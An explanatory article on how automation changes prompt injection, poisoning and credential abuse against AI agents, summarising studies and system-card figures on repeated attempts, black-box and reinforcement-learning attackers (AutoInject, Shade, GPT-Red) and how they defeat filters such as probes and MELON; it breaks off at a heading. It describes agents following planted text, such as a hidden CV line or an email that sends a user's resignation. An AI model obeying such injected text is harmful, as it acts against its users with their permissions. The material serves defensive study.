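# How Automation Changes Familiar Attacks on AI Agents

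## What are the familiar attacks on AI agents, and what does automating them change?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a browser, a shell, email or a code repository. Attackers have three well-known ways of turning one against the people it works for. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or operator. Poisoning means planting harmful content in something an AI system later trusts, and credential abuse means using a stolen or exposed password, key or token to act as its owner. All three predate automated attacks on agents. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces research on poisoned machine-learning models to the early 2010s. Prompt injection got its name in 2022, and people have stolen passwords for about as long as passwords have existed.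 Software that launches, repeats and adapts these attacks is newer, and its target is often software too.

### One task, and where an attacker can enter

"Agent" has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes an agent as a system that uses outside tools to pursue a user's goals. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes it as software that prompts a model, acts on the output, and feeds the result into the next prompt. NIST's description is more useful here because attacks enter through that loop.

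Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to read a new bug report in a public software project and propose a fix. The steps below condense the loop described in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026).

1. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, assembles a prompt from the operator's standing instructions and the developer's request. Wang and colleagues class both as trusted.
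2. The harness may add passages from a document store, notes from the agent's stored memory, or an instruction file from the repository. Somebody may have tampered with any of these months ago.
3. The model produces a tool call, meaning the name of a tool and its settings. Here the call fetches the bug report. If the tool is a third party's plug-in, a dishonest plug-in is another way in.
4. The harness runs the call and puts the text of the report into the same context as everything above. In a public project more or less anyone can file a bug report, so this is the easiest entrance.
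5. The cycle repeats. The model reads code, drafts a fix and calls a tool that submits it. To submit, the harness presents a token, a string that the repository accepts as proof of permission. A thief with a copy of the token can skip steps 1 to 4 entirely.

The token in step 5 is a machine identity, meaning an account or token that belongs to software rather than a person. It is hard to decide how much the token should permit. The usual principle is least privilege, which gives each account or agent only the access its task needs, but nobody knows in advance which files a bug fix will touch. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from NIST, asks for public comment on how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. The tempting shortcut is to issue a token that grants broad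 access and lasts a long time.

### Prompt injection, and why models fall for it

In direct prompt injection the attacker is the user. A visitor to a shop's support chatbot might tell it to forget the shop's instructions and answer only in rhyme. Indirect prompt injection places the instructions in material the agent reads while working. The attacker is then whoever supplied that material, as Chhabra, Datta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agentic AI Security*, and the user is often the victim. David C gives a mild example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview.

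The title of that post refers to an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which set the structure of the command before the user's input arrives, so the database treats the input only as data. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes the difference between that attack and prompt injection to grammar. A parser can use the database language's grammar to tell commands from content, but English has no such grammar, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. David C writes that there is only ever the "next token" inside the model.

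Developers use tags to mark which text comes from the user, which comes from a tool, and which is the model's own reasoning. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether a model's internal states reflect these tags. The researchers trained simple classifiers to recover the tag from the model's activations, using identical web text wrapped in different tags so that the classifiers could learn only the tags' effects. They then ran the classifiers on a conversation in which every passage carried the user's tag. The classifiers still gave passages in the style of the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning, the same as under correct tags.

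Over 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifiers measured the least confusion to 70% where they measured the most. This correlation could have other explanations, but a further test comes closer to showing cause. Ye and colleagues took forged reasoning that had gotten models to comply and removed its style while keeping its argument, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

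Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, approach the same weakness mathematically. They ask how well anyone could tell trusted from untrusted text by looking only at the model's internal representation of it. If the two sources are equally common, the smallest achievable error rate is

½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 when the two sets of representations have identical distributions to 1 when they never overlap. At a TV of 0.9 the best possible classifier is still wrong 5% of the time. Pant and colleagues add that untrusted text feeds into the same computation that decides whether to refuse a request or call a tool, and that a finite amount of training cannot cover the unlimited ways of encoding one message. They conclude that no defence working solely inside such a model can guarantee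 perfect prevention.

For single words the overlap is trivial, since "the" has the same starting representation in an instruction and in a bug report. For the deeper states, where context has already altered each word, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap and do not derive it, though measurements by Ye and colleagues make the assumption look reasonable. The theorem gives no rate at which injections succeed, so it is compatible with a model that resists nearly all of them. It also does not apply where something outside the model enforces the separation, such as a conventional program that decides whether a tool call may go ahead.

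Tools make the confusion more harmful, because an agent that follows the wrong instruction acts with its owner's permissions, while a chatbot only produces wrong text. Security engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a program that someone without authority tricks into misusing its own. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and advises designers to limit the damage instead of counting on a complete fix.

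### Poisoning and credential abuse

NIST's glossary limits "poisoning attacks" to interference with a model during its training, but the main text of the same publication also applies the word to document stores. This section uses the broader sense common in work on agents, in which the target may be training data, stored memory, a document store, a plug-in or an instruction file. In a harmless case, a colleague might add a false note to a scheduling agent's memory saying that the office closes at noon on Fridays, and the agent might still be turning down Friday afternoon meetings weeks later.

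Poisoning an agent's memory or plug-ins overlaps with indirect prompt injection. A poisoned memory may contain an injected instruction, and NIST classifies the poisoning of document stores as indirect injection. Timing is a workable way to distinguish the two. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes in its threat model that the malicious memory or plug-in is already in place when an innocent task begins. A malicious bug report can mislead an agent when it reads the report, while a malicious note in memory can mislead it on every later task that retrieves the note.

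Attackers can abuse credentials without confusing a model. For example, someone who reads the office calendar's password off a whiteboard can log in and rename the Monday meeting. Agents give attackers more credentials to find, since each agent needs its own tokens or borrows its user's. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, includes "Identity and Privilege Abuse" in its list for agents, according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*. The entry covers agents that reuse or leak inherited credentials.

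Attackers can also combine these techniques. They can use an injection to make an agent hand over its token, after which they no longer need the agent. Or they can leave the token where it is and have the agent use it.

### Degrees of automation

An automated attack is one in which software generates and launches the attempts. That covers very different machinery.

The simplest automated attack is a fixed script, which posts the same text in many places or works through a list of stolen passwords, and does not change after a failure. Much published work on prompt injection supplies material for such scripts. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues collected up to October 2025, 23 relied on manual design or rules of thumb, and 16 of those used hand-written templates. An attack that uses a language model can still fall into this category. Ye and colleagues had a model write a new forgery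 for each request, but they submitted each one once and never revised it.

An optimiser makes an attempt, scores the result, revises the text and tries again. The other 14 papers in the collection use this method. Six of them compute the revisions from the target model's internal weights, which an outsider usually lacks, while eight need only sampling or a kind of artificial breeding of prompts. Ruan and colleagues tested their defence against an attacker of this sort, which keeps the same malicious goal but rewrites its prompt using the target agent's response and a judge's feedback. It tries each version in a fresh environment and keeps the strongest. An optimiser depends on that feedback and searches only for what someone has specified.

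An attacking agent is an AI agent that chooses and carries out the steps of an attack itself. It might look over a target, try an injection, find a token and switch to using that, without anyone having planned the sequence. The public cases to examine are the hackerbot-claw campaign against code repositories and the intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Attackers can also use AI without handing it control of the attack. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) reports that malicious actors build AI models into their workflows to automate reconnaissance and develop tools, but a person could still be making every important decision. Machines were already finding and exploiting software flaws from start to finish in 2016, in a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Xu and colleagues note that earlier agents followed predefined rules. Language models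 let current agents handle a broader range of situations, including ones their designers did not foresee.

The victim may be automated too, even when the attacker is not. A person can write one malicious bug report by hand, and the agent that reads it will carry out the planted instruction at machine speed, with no person in between. Chhabra and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a 2025 exploit against Microsoft's Copilot assistant, in which an email could trigger a leak of sensitive data without the user doing anything. The recipient of an ordinary phishing email has to click, and may hesitate or ask a colleague first. Operators can partly restore this human check by requiring approval for risky actions, though the Frontier Model Forum warns that users may click through such requests without reading them.

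### What automation changes

Automating an attack changes the cost per attempt, the number of attempts, the time between steps, and the number of targets an attacker tries at once.

Much of security works by discouraging attackers. No test can prove a model safe, but NIST still defends testing models against attack, partly because it can make an attack take more effort or skill than a would-be attacker has to offer. Automation weakens this deterrent because a program supplies the effort. Attackers still need accounts and must pay for computing, and an optimiser's search can be expensive, but once they have found a working text, they can send it again for almost nothing.

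Attackers can make more attempts when each one costs less, up to a point. NIST lists limiting each user's queries among the measures that may make attacks harder, and such a limit applies to programs as well as people. Indirect injection is also limited because an attempt happens only when the agent reads the planted material. Setting an agent to read every new bug report on arrival largely removes that limit. More attempts also produce more failures, and David C suggests watching for failed tool calls as an early sign that someone is refining an attack.

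Automation can shorten the time between an attack's steps, which is a separate effect from increasing the number of attempts. A script can make thousands of attempts overnight, but a password it steals may go unused until the person running it wakes up. An attacking agent goes straight on to the next step. The delay also disappears when the victim is automated, because an agent that is tricked by malicious text takes the harmful action immediately after reading it. A one-hour expiry on an access token therefore protects much less against software that uses the token immediately than against a person who must first work out what it opens.

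An attacker can reach many targets by putting the same text into many bug reports, and one poisoned document can reach every agent that retrieves it. NIST notes that prompts optimised against one model may also work on others, so an attacker could use the results of one search against several victims.

Automation leaves the techniques mostly unchanged. In May 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, and partner agencies in five countries warned in joint guidance on adopting agents that attackers can target agents with existing methods. They give the example of a phishing email that now carries a malicious prompt for the agent monitoring the inbox. Optimisers are a partial exception. Chhabra and colleagues report that some produce strings of gibberish that no human attacker would think to write. Even so, these strings are untrusted text that steers the model, like the hidden line in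 the CV.

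## Why is a low success rate per attempt no longer reassuring?

AI developers often report a model's resistance to prompt injection as a per-attempt success rate, the chance that a single attack attempt works. A rate of 0.24% may well be safe against a person who has to type out each attempt. But a program can make a thousand attempts, or one against each of a thousand agents, so the relevant number becomes the chance that at least one of them works.

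### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Call the per-attempt success rate p and the number of attempts k. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If p is the same every time and the attempts are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next, the probability that all k fail is (1 − p)^k. An attacker needs only one success, and the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a small probability p of succeeding, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is about k × p while k × p is well below 1, so doubling the attempts roughly doubles the risk. When k reaches 1/p, the chance is about 63%.

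Developers publish test results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. *When an AI agent came knocking*, a post by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper for the monitoring company Datadog, quotes the card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's early-2026 model. An attacker with 100 attempts had a 21.7% chance of at least one success. That implies a success rate per attempt of 1 − 0.783^(1/100), or about 0.24%. At that rate, one attempt a day would give a 59% chance of success within a year, and 1,000 attempts would give 91%.

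Hamsen and colleagues quote worse attack success rates for two older models, 40.7% within 100 attempts for Sonnet 4.5 and 58.4% within 10 for Haiku 4.5. These figures imply success rates per attempt of about 0.52% and 8.4%. On a single attempt, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 would look almost equally safe, since both would resist more than 99% of the time.

All three models are now outdated. In the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic confirms the 21.7% only for the setting in which the model reasons at length before acting. With that setting off, the figure was 14.8%. Both figures are averages over 19 scenarios, which makes the 91% above much less certain than the formula suggests.

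### Why the curve flattens

The formula assumes one value of p, but a published average combines tasks on which p may differ greatly. Results for Opus 4.5, the predecessor of Opus 4.6, show this effect. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the attack success rates against Opus 4.5 at 1, 10 and 100 attempts, from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. The last two columns below are calculated from two different assumptions about p.

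| Attempts | Reported | If p is 4.7% on every task | If p is 7.5% on 63% of tasks and zero on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 63% |

A single value of p fits the figure for 10 attempts tolerably well but the figure for 100 badly. Splitting the tasks into a vulnerable group and an immune group reproduces all three figures. Other mixtures would fit too, and 100 attempts aren't enough to distinguish tasks where the attack never works from those where it works very rarely. But the general explanation is that the attack succeeds early on the easy tasks, and later attempts are mostly wasted on tasks where it hardly ever works.

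The 63% figure is out of date because Anthropic and Gray Swan later corrected grading errors in the benchmark. The Opus 4.6 card reports 16.5% for Opus 4.5 in 100 attempts. The flattening also appears in that card's separate test of Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen. An attacking program succeeded on 17.8% of single attempts. When given 200 attempts, it succeeded at least once in 78.6% of cases. If every attempt had the same 17.8% chance of success, the second figure would be practically 100%.

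If all 19 scenarios were equally hard, the success rate against Opus 4.6 after 1,000 attempts would be 91%. If instead attacks succeeded in about four scenarios within the first 100 attempts and could never succeed in the other fifteen, the rate would still be about 21.7%. Any mixture of fixed values of p gives a rate between these two. Even the lower rate is about ninety times the rate for one attempt that the formula implies. An attacker that learns from its failures could exceed this range, because optimisers raise p itself.

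In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found the same pattern when it tested an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet in simulated workplaces. CAISI's *Technical Blog* describes five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger to running an untrusted program. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average with one attempt at each task, and 80% with 25 attempts. A language model's output is partly random, so an identical attack can fail once and work the next time.

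CAISI found large differences in success rate between tasks. If the rate had been 57% per attempt on every task, 25 attempts would have almost guaranteed success. Running the untrusted program had a high success rate, while stealing a large amount of the user's data had a low one. Because data theft could still do great harm, CAISI recommends looking at each task separately as well as at the average. The experiment covered only five tasks and one model, so the exact numbers are tentative, but it shows that a test with a single attempt can understate the risk.

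### What the system cards of late 2026 report

VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four large developers in mid-2026, and only Anthropic's showed attack success rates growing with the number of attempts. OpenAI gave a single score, and Google gave no prompt injection results for its Gemini 3 models. By September, OpenAI was also publishing results for multiple attempts.

Both companies now use a newer Gray Swan benchmark for indirect prompt injection, with attacks drawn from public competitions. In one competition, according to CAISI, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 models, and at least one attack succeeded against every model. Gray Swan picked about 1,800 attacks that had worked on several models. Each attempt in the benchmark uses one of these ready-made attacks in a scenario, so the attacker does not adapt to the model being tested.

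Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports an attack success rate of 0.1% at one attempt, 0.7% at 10 and 1.0% at 15. For Claude Opus 5, the rates are 0.4%, 3.6% and 4.8%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 8.5% at 15 attempts, down from 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's card also reports 9.2% for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and between 24% and 53% for most other developers' models.

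The safeguards differed between models, so this is only a rough ranking. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their prompt injection filters but left on the general classifiers, which pass some requests about biology or hacking to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in 23% of the Fable 5.1 runs. OpenAI supplied a version of Astra with safeguards enabled. Anthropic believes Gray Swan tested other companies' models through their public services, with whatever protection those include.

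The lowest figures also rest on very few successful attacks. Fable 5.1's results come from five in 7,124 runs, so a few more or fewer would change them noticeably. Results also depend on which attacks are tested. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* earlier reported 2.0% at 15 attempts for Opus 5. Anthropic's September card reports 4.8% for the same model, on a version of the benchmark with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. The models also change quickly. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a successor to Fable 5.1 with its own system card.

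OpenAI also runs an internal test with an automated attacker and reports those results per query. Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, against 96.23% for its predecessor, so the failure rate fell by a factor of about 18. If every query were equally hard, the remaining 0.21% would still give an attacker a 19% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts and an 88% chance in 1,000. The actual chances are probably lower, for the same reason that the Opus 4.5 curve flattened.

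OpenAI's score for jailbreaks, which are prompts that a user writes to get harmful help from a model, accounts for repeated attempts. A model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts. A similar score for prompt injection would be more useful to someone deploying an agent than an average per query.

### Filters and repeated attempts

Anthropic's card reports a harsher test. Gray Swan trained an attacking program called Shade against earlier Claude models in 40 coding scenarios, then ran it unchanged against newer models in the same scenarios. Each attack counts as one attempt, and Shade is allowed 200 attempts per scenario. Gray Swan ran the test with and without Anthropic's probes, a filter that inspects the results of tool calls for injected instructions before the model acts on them. It then repeated the test with a version of Shade trained for longer and on more varied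 attacks. The table gives the results for Fable 5.1.

| Attacker | Probes | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Shade | Off | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Original Shade | On | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Stronger Shade | Off | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Stronger Shade | On | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |

The top row is strong evidence against a single value of p. Nine scenarios survived all 200 attempts, but if every attempt had a 9.26% chance of success, the odds of even one surviving would be about one in seven million.

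The probes prevented more than three-quarters of each attacker's successful attempts. Against the original Shade, they cut the number of vulnerable scenarios from 31 to 18. Against the stronger attacker, the number fell only from 38 to 36, because an attacker with 200 attempts can still succeed when most of them are blocked. Repeated attempts give an attacker more chances to get past a filter that sometimes misses attacks, but they don't help against a fixed rule that forbids a tool call.

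These numbers are poor estimates of real-world risk. Anthropic calls the setting "deliberately permissive", since real attackers usually cannot practise on the exact deployment they want to attack. The results are also weak evidence about Fable 5.1 itself, because the general classifiers routed 95% of the answered requests in the original test to Opus 4.8, and about 64% in the stronger one, and every successful attack came from a request that Opus 4.8 answered. However, a customer would get the same combination of models, so the combined rate is the relevant one for deployment.

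Shade also attacked Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 in 14 scenarios where they operated a computer through its screen. Without probes, it succeeded in only 0.07% of attempts against Fable 5.1 and 0.18% against Opus 5. That works out to two successes against Fable 5.1, each in a different scenario, and five against Opus 5, all in the same one. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded more often per attempt but in fewer scenarios, so which model is safer depends on whether the attacker gets one attempt or 200.

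A measured success rate of zero needs similarly careful reading. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests directly in the stronger coding test, and none of those attacks worked. When n independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). For 2,826 attempts that is roughly 0.1%, which would give an attacker with 1,000 attempts about a two-in-three chance of succeeding at least once. The true rate may be far lower, but a test of this size cannot show that. A zero also applies only to the attacks in the test. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Shade had failed completely against Opus 4.6 in coding, even with 200 attempts. By September the stronger version of Shade had succeeded in all 40 scenarios against the newer Opus 5.

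### One attempt against many agents

An attacker does not have to keep trying the same agent. Anthropic gives the example of one malicious email that goes to a thousand inboxes, each with an agent that summarises the mail. If N agents read the text and each follows it with probability p, the expected number of successes is

N × p

With p at 0.1%, a thousand agents give one expected success and a million give a thousand.

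Repeated attempts on one agent bring diminishing returns because the agent may be doing a task on which the attack never works. This offers little protection when an attacker targets many agents. Each additional agent may be doing a different task, so the expected number of successes is still the average value of p multiplied by the number of agents. An attacker who will accept any victim can ignore the agents that resist.

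The expected number of compromised agents does not depend on whether the outcomes are independent, but the spread around it does. If the outcomes are independent, about 63% of mailings will compromise at least one agent, and very few will compromise more than four. But if the thousand agents all use the same model with nearly the same instructions, a text that works on one will probably work on many others. In the extreme case, one text in a thousand compromises every agent and the other 999 compromise none. The average is still one success per mailing, but the harm comes in a single large incident, and a long run of harmless mailings would be little evidence of how bad that incident could be.

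Whether a 0.1% success rate per attempt is acceptable depends on how many agents the attack reaches. For a company with one agent, a single malicious mailing carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of compromise. A developer whose model reads mail for a million users should expect about a thousand compromised agents if the same mailing reaches all of them.

### What limits repetition

If attempts were free and invisible, almost any p above zero would eventually be enough. In practice attackers run into several limits.

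A rate limit only delays an attacker. At ten attempts a day, 1,000 attempts take 100 days, which may be long enough for the developer to replace the model or for someone to notice the attack.

The average cost of a successful attack is the cost per attempt divided by the success rate. An attacker who succeeds on 0.24% of attempts needs about 409 attempts on average for one success, so if each attempt costs a dollar, a success costs about $409. Halving the success rate doubles this cost, so a low rate still helps defenders, especially when the attacker has little to gain. If the attack never works on a particular task, the attacker spends money for nothing and can't know this for certain in advance.

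Exposure is probably the most important limit. Anthropic notes in discussing its 200-attempt tests that repetition raises the chance of detection, and the effect can be large. Suppose each failed attempt has a probability d of getting the attacker banned for good. The chance of succeeding before the ban is then

p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

however many attempts the attacker is willing to make. With p at 0.24% and d at 5%, this comes to 4.7%, compared with the 91% that 1,000 unhindered attempts would give. If d is only 1%, it is about 20%.

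The calculation assumes that detection leads to a ban and that the ban holds, but neither is guaranteed. Hamsen and colleagues describe a monitoring system that flagged a malicious code contribution within seconds, yet the same attacker submitted another 18 minutes later. Attackers can also open new accounts. With d at 5%, twenty accounts that the defender cannot link would raise the chance of success from 4.7% to 62%. Banning accounts then works mainly by making the attacker pay for new ones, and software can automate much of the work of opening them.

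Attackers can weaken this limit further by spreading their attempts over many organisations. A company that receives one malicious email sees at most one failure, which looks like an isolated oddity. The mail provider or the model's developer may be handling thousands of copies, so it is much better placed to recognise them as a single attack.

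## How well can machines find injections that work?

An optimiser can raise its per-attempt success rate by learning from its failures. In published experiments, such programs hijack small or older models roughly half the time. A modest search against OpenAI's GPT-5, a 2025 model, succeeded on about 5% of attempts. OpenAI has since trained a much stronger attacker against its own models, then retrained those models using the attacks it found.

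### How the search works

An optimiser repeats four steps, which *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) calls propose, score, select and update. Scoring is the difficult part because nearly every candidate fails early in a search, and a pass-or-fail result, such as whether the agent sent the attacker's email, doesn't show which failures came close. The optimiser therefore needs a finer score that measures how close each candidate came to working.

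Gradient-based search gets this signal from the target model's weights. Let c be the part of the agent's context that the attacker cannot change, x the planted text, and y a reply in which the agent goes along with the attacker. The search looks for the x that maximises

P(y | c, x)

which is the probability that the model gives to y. Anyone with the weights can estimate how swapping one token of x (a word or fragment of a word) would change this probability. The program tries the swaps that look best, keeps the winner and repeats. The resulting text is usually gibberish.

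Black-box search requires only sending text to the target and reading its responses. One language model writes candidate injections, and another grades the target's responses, for example from 1 to 10. The first model uses the grades to revise its candidates. The program runs several lines of attempts in parallel and drops the weakest. The resulting injections read as ordinary English.

Reinforcement learning changes the attacking model itself. After each batch of attempts, training rewards the successful ones and adjusts the model's weights so that it produces more texts like them. This takes more resources at the start, but a well-trained attacker can apply what it has learned to tasks and targets that were not in its training.

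### Searching without the weights works better

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compares gradient-based search with black-box search on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated email, bank accounts, travel bookings and Slack messages. In each of these four settings, the study pairs each of five ordinary user tasks with each of four malicious ones, for 80 pairs in total. A conventional program checks whether the agent carried out the malicious action, so an agent that only promises to do it does not count.

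The researchers ran each method four times independently and tried every resulting text six times. They also ran a "universal" version of each search, which looks for a single wrapper text that works when placed around many different malicious requests. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Search method | Qwen3-4B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, one task at a time | 23.0% | under 1% |
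| Gradient, universal | 24.1% | under 1% |
| Black-box, one task at a time | 44.6% | 4.5% |
| Black-box, universal | 45.2% | 4.7% |

Qwen3-4B is a small model whose weights anyone can download. GPT-5's weights are secret, so the gradient figures in its column come from texts that the researchers optimised on open models and then reused on GPT-5. The black-box searches queried GPT-5 directly.

Access to a model's weights helped very little in finding injections. When Hofer and colleagues replaced gradient-guided token swaps with random ones in two of the four settings, the success rate was about 33%, compared with 25% with the gradient. Gradient search also took 1.5 hours per run on a high-end chip, compared with 0.6 hours for black-box search. Nasr and colleagues likewise call current gradient methods unreliable and recommend working directly with text. Keeping a model's weights secret therefore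 gives little protection against automated injection if outsiders can query the model.

GPT-5 was less safe than the 5% figure suggests. For 30% of the task pairs, at least one of the four universal runs succeeded, compared with about 14% when the search handled one task at a time. The universal texts worked on more pairs, but less reliably on each. None of them worked against GPT-5 on the travel tasks, which the researchers had kept out of the universal search.

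The kind of text that worked also depended on the target model. Qwen3-4B often obeyed the first message that claimed authority and told it to drop its task, while GPT-5 mostly ignored such orders. Successful attacks on GPT-5 presented the malicious action as a normal part of a document or as a step that the user's request required. These attacks are harder to recognise because legitimate documents also contain instructions.

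GPT-5 often defeated an attack by asking the user for more details before acting. AgentDojo counts this as a failed attack because no simulated user answers. A real user might say yes, so the benchmark probably overstates the model's resistance to attacks somewhat.

### Attackers that refuse, and graders that err

Black-box search needs a language model that will write attacks, and commercial models often refuse. With GPT-5-mini as the attacker, about 47% of the outputs left over from failed searches were empty or contained a refusal. In some cases the attacker wrote a correctly formatted injection that warned the target not to trust it. After Hofer and colleagues changed the attacker's instructions and the grading, the share of empty outputs and refusals fell to about 23%.

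Using the full GPT-5 as the attacker reduced refusals further and raised the universal search's success rate from 10.7% to 45.2% against Qwen3-4B and from 0.4% to 4.7% against GPT-5. The gain was much smaller when the search handled one task at a time. Finding a text that works across many situations seems to require a capable model, so this kind of search should improve as general models do, unless they also refuse more often.

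Refusals by the model generating the attacks are a weak barrier in the long run. Nasr and colleagues used a base model with no safety training for their reinforcement-learning attacks, and an attacker can also train a small model to generate injections.

The grader, GPT-5-mini, was also a weakness. It identified every successful attack on Qwen3-4B, but only about half of the attacks it predicted would succeed did so. On GPT-5, the proportion was 29%. Much of the search was therefore wasted on attacks that didn't work, and a better grader would probably raise the success rates in the table.

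### Training a small attacker

In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) trained an attacker called AutoInject from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. AutoInject needs no access to the target's weights or internal probabilities, and it could make at most 260 queries for each task pair.

The training method compares the attempts in a group and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, all the scores are equal and the attacker learns nothing. Chen and colleagues addressed this by using a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge whether each new text looked more likely to succeed than the best one so far. Failed attempts then get different scores, so training can continue until an attempt succeeds.

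On the full AgentDojo benchmark of 949 task pairs, AutoInject succeeded on 58.0% of pairs against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the best hand-written template succeeded on 23.6%. Against GPT-5-nano, the smallest model in the GPT-5 family, AutoInject succeeded on 11.5% and the best hand-written template on 1.6%.

Part of that gap comes from repetition, since a template is one fixed text and AutoInject can try hundreds. A test on the banking tasks helps separate the effect of repetition from that of learning. Against GPT-5-nano, the small model succeeded on 17.4% of pairs when it had no training or comparison scores and just kept its best attempt, while the full method succeeded on 36.6%. Against the weaker GPT-4.1-nano, the untrained version already succeeded on 90.5%, which left little room for training to help. Learning seems to matter most against models that resist the obvious attempts.

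The attacker also had feedback that someone planting text on a web page would normally lack, because its reward included whether the agent completed the user's original task. This feedback favoured attacks that left the user's work intact. Agents running GPT-5-nano completed 90% of user tasks under attack and 80% without one, so a user who judged the agent by its results would have had no reason to suspect an attack.

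### Defences that had passed their own tests

Developers of defences often test them on a fixed list of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against injections and jailbreaks, choosing a method to suit each one. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

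Two of the defences change the prompt, one by marking which text to trust and the other by repeating the user's request after the untrusted material. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, while black-box search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the rates were 2% and 96%. Filters that look for injections did little better, though the search succeeded only 71% of the time against one of them, PIGuard.

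The attack on a defence called MELON worked better with knowledge of the defence's design. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent still makes the same tool calls. A search without this information succeeded 76% of the time. When the researchers described the defence to the attacking model, it learned to write injections that made the agent act differently in the two runs, and the success rate rose to 95%.

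These are close to worst-case results. Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers plenty of computing power to test whether each defence could be broken at all, and the attackers could often see scores or outputs that a real system would hide. Success depends heavily on how much help the attacker gets. AutoInject, with its 260 queries, succeeded only 22% of the time against the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign on a set of especially hard tasks. That is well above the best template's 3%, but far below 96%.

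People were still better than programs in this study. More than 500 participants competed for $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat all 40 challenges. On a subset where the researchers compared the two directly, the participants succeeded in every case and the automated search succeeded in 69%.

### Developers attack their own products

In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI described how it used a trained attacker model to find injections that work on Atlas, its browser with a built-in agent. The attacker could propose an injection, watch a simulation of how the agent would react, including the agent's private reasoning, and revise the text several times before submitting it. In one demonstration, it planted an email that led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had only asked for an out-of-office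 reply. OpenAI retrained the agent on the attacks it found and shipped the new version to all users, but did not report success rates from before or after the retraining.

In July 2026, *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) gave figures for an attacker of the same name that OpenAI keeps for internal use. The researchers started from GPT-5.5 and trained it against a varied group of defending models that were learning at the same time. The attacker was rewarded for successful attacks, and the defenders for resisting them while still finishing their tasks. In each exercise, GPT-Red could alter only material that an outsider might plausibly control, such as one search result or a few unimportant files. Its training used about as much computing as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's production models.

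Training the attacker against one defender at a time worked badly because it settled on a narrow set of tricks. When it trained against many defenders, it had to look for each one's particular weaknesses.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a post that accompanied the paper, reports that GPT-Red beat GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios from a public competition, compared with 13% for human attackers. This seems to reverse the earlier result, where people did better, but the two comparisons differ. Wallace and colleagues replaced the human-written attack in each scenario with one from GPT-Red, which could practise on the target first. In the earlier competition, a challenge counted as beaten if any of 500 people succeeded. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider. Even so, GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human attackers on these scenarios without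 the special training or any practice, so the machines had clearly improved.

GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It developed its attack on a simulation and then used it on the real agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order.

### How much retraining helped

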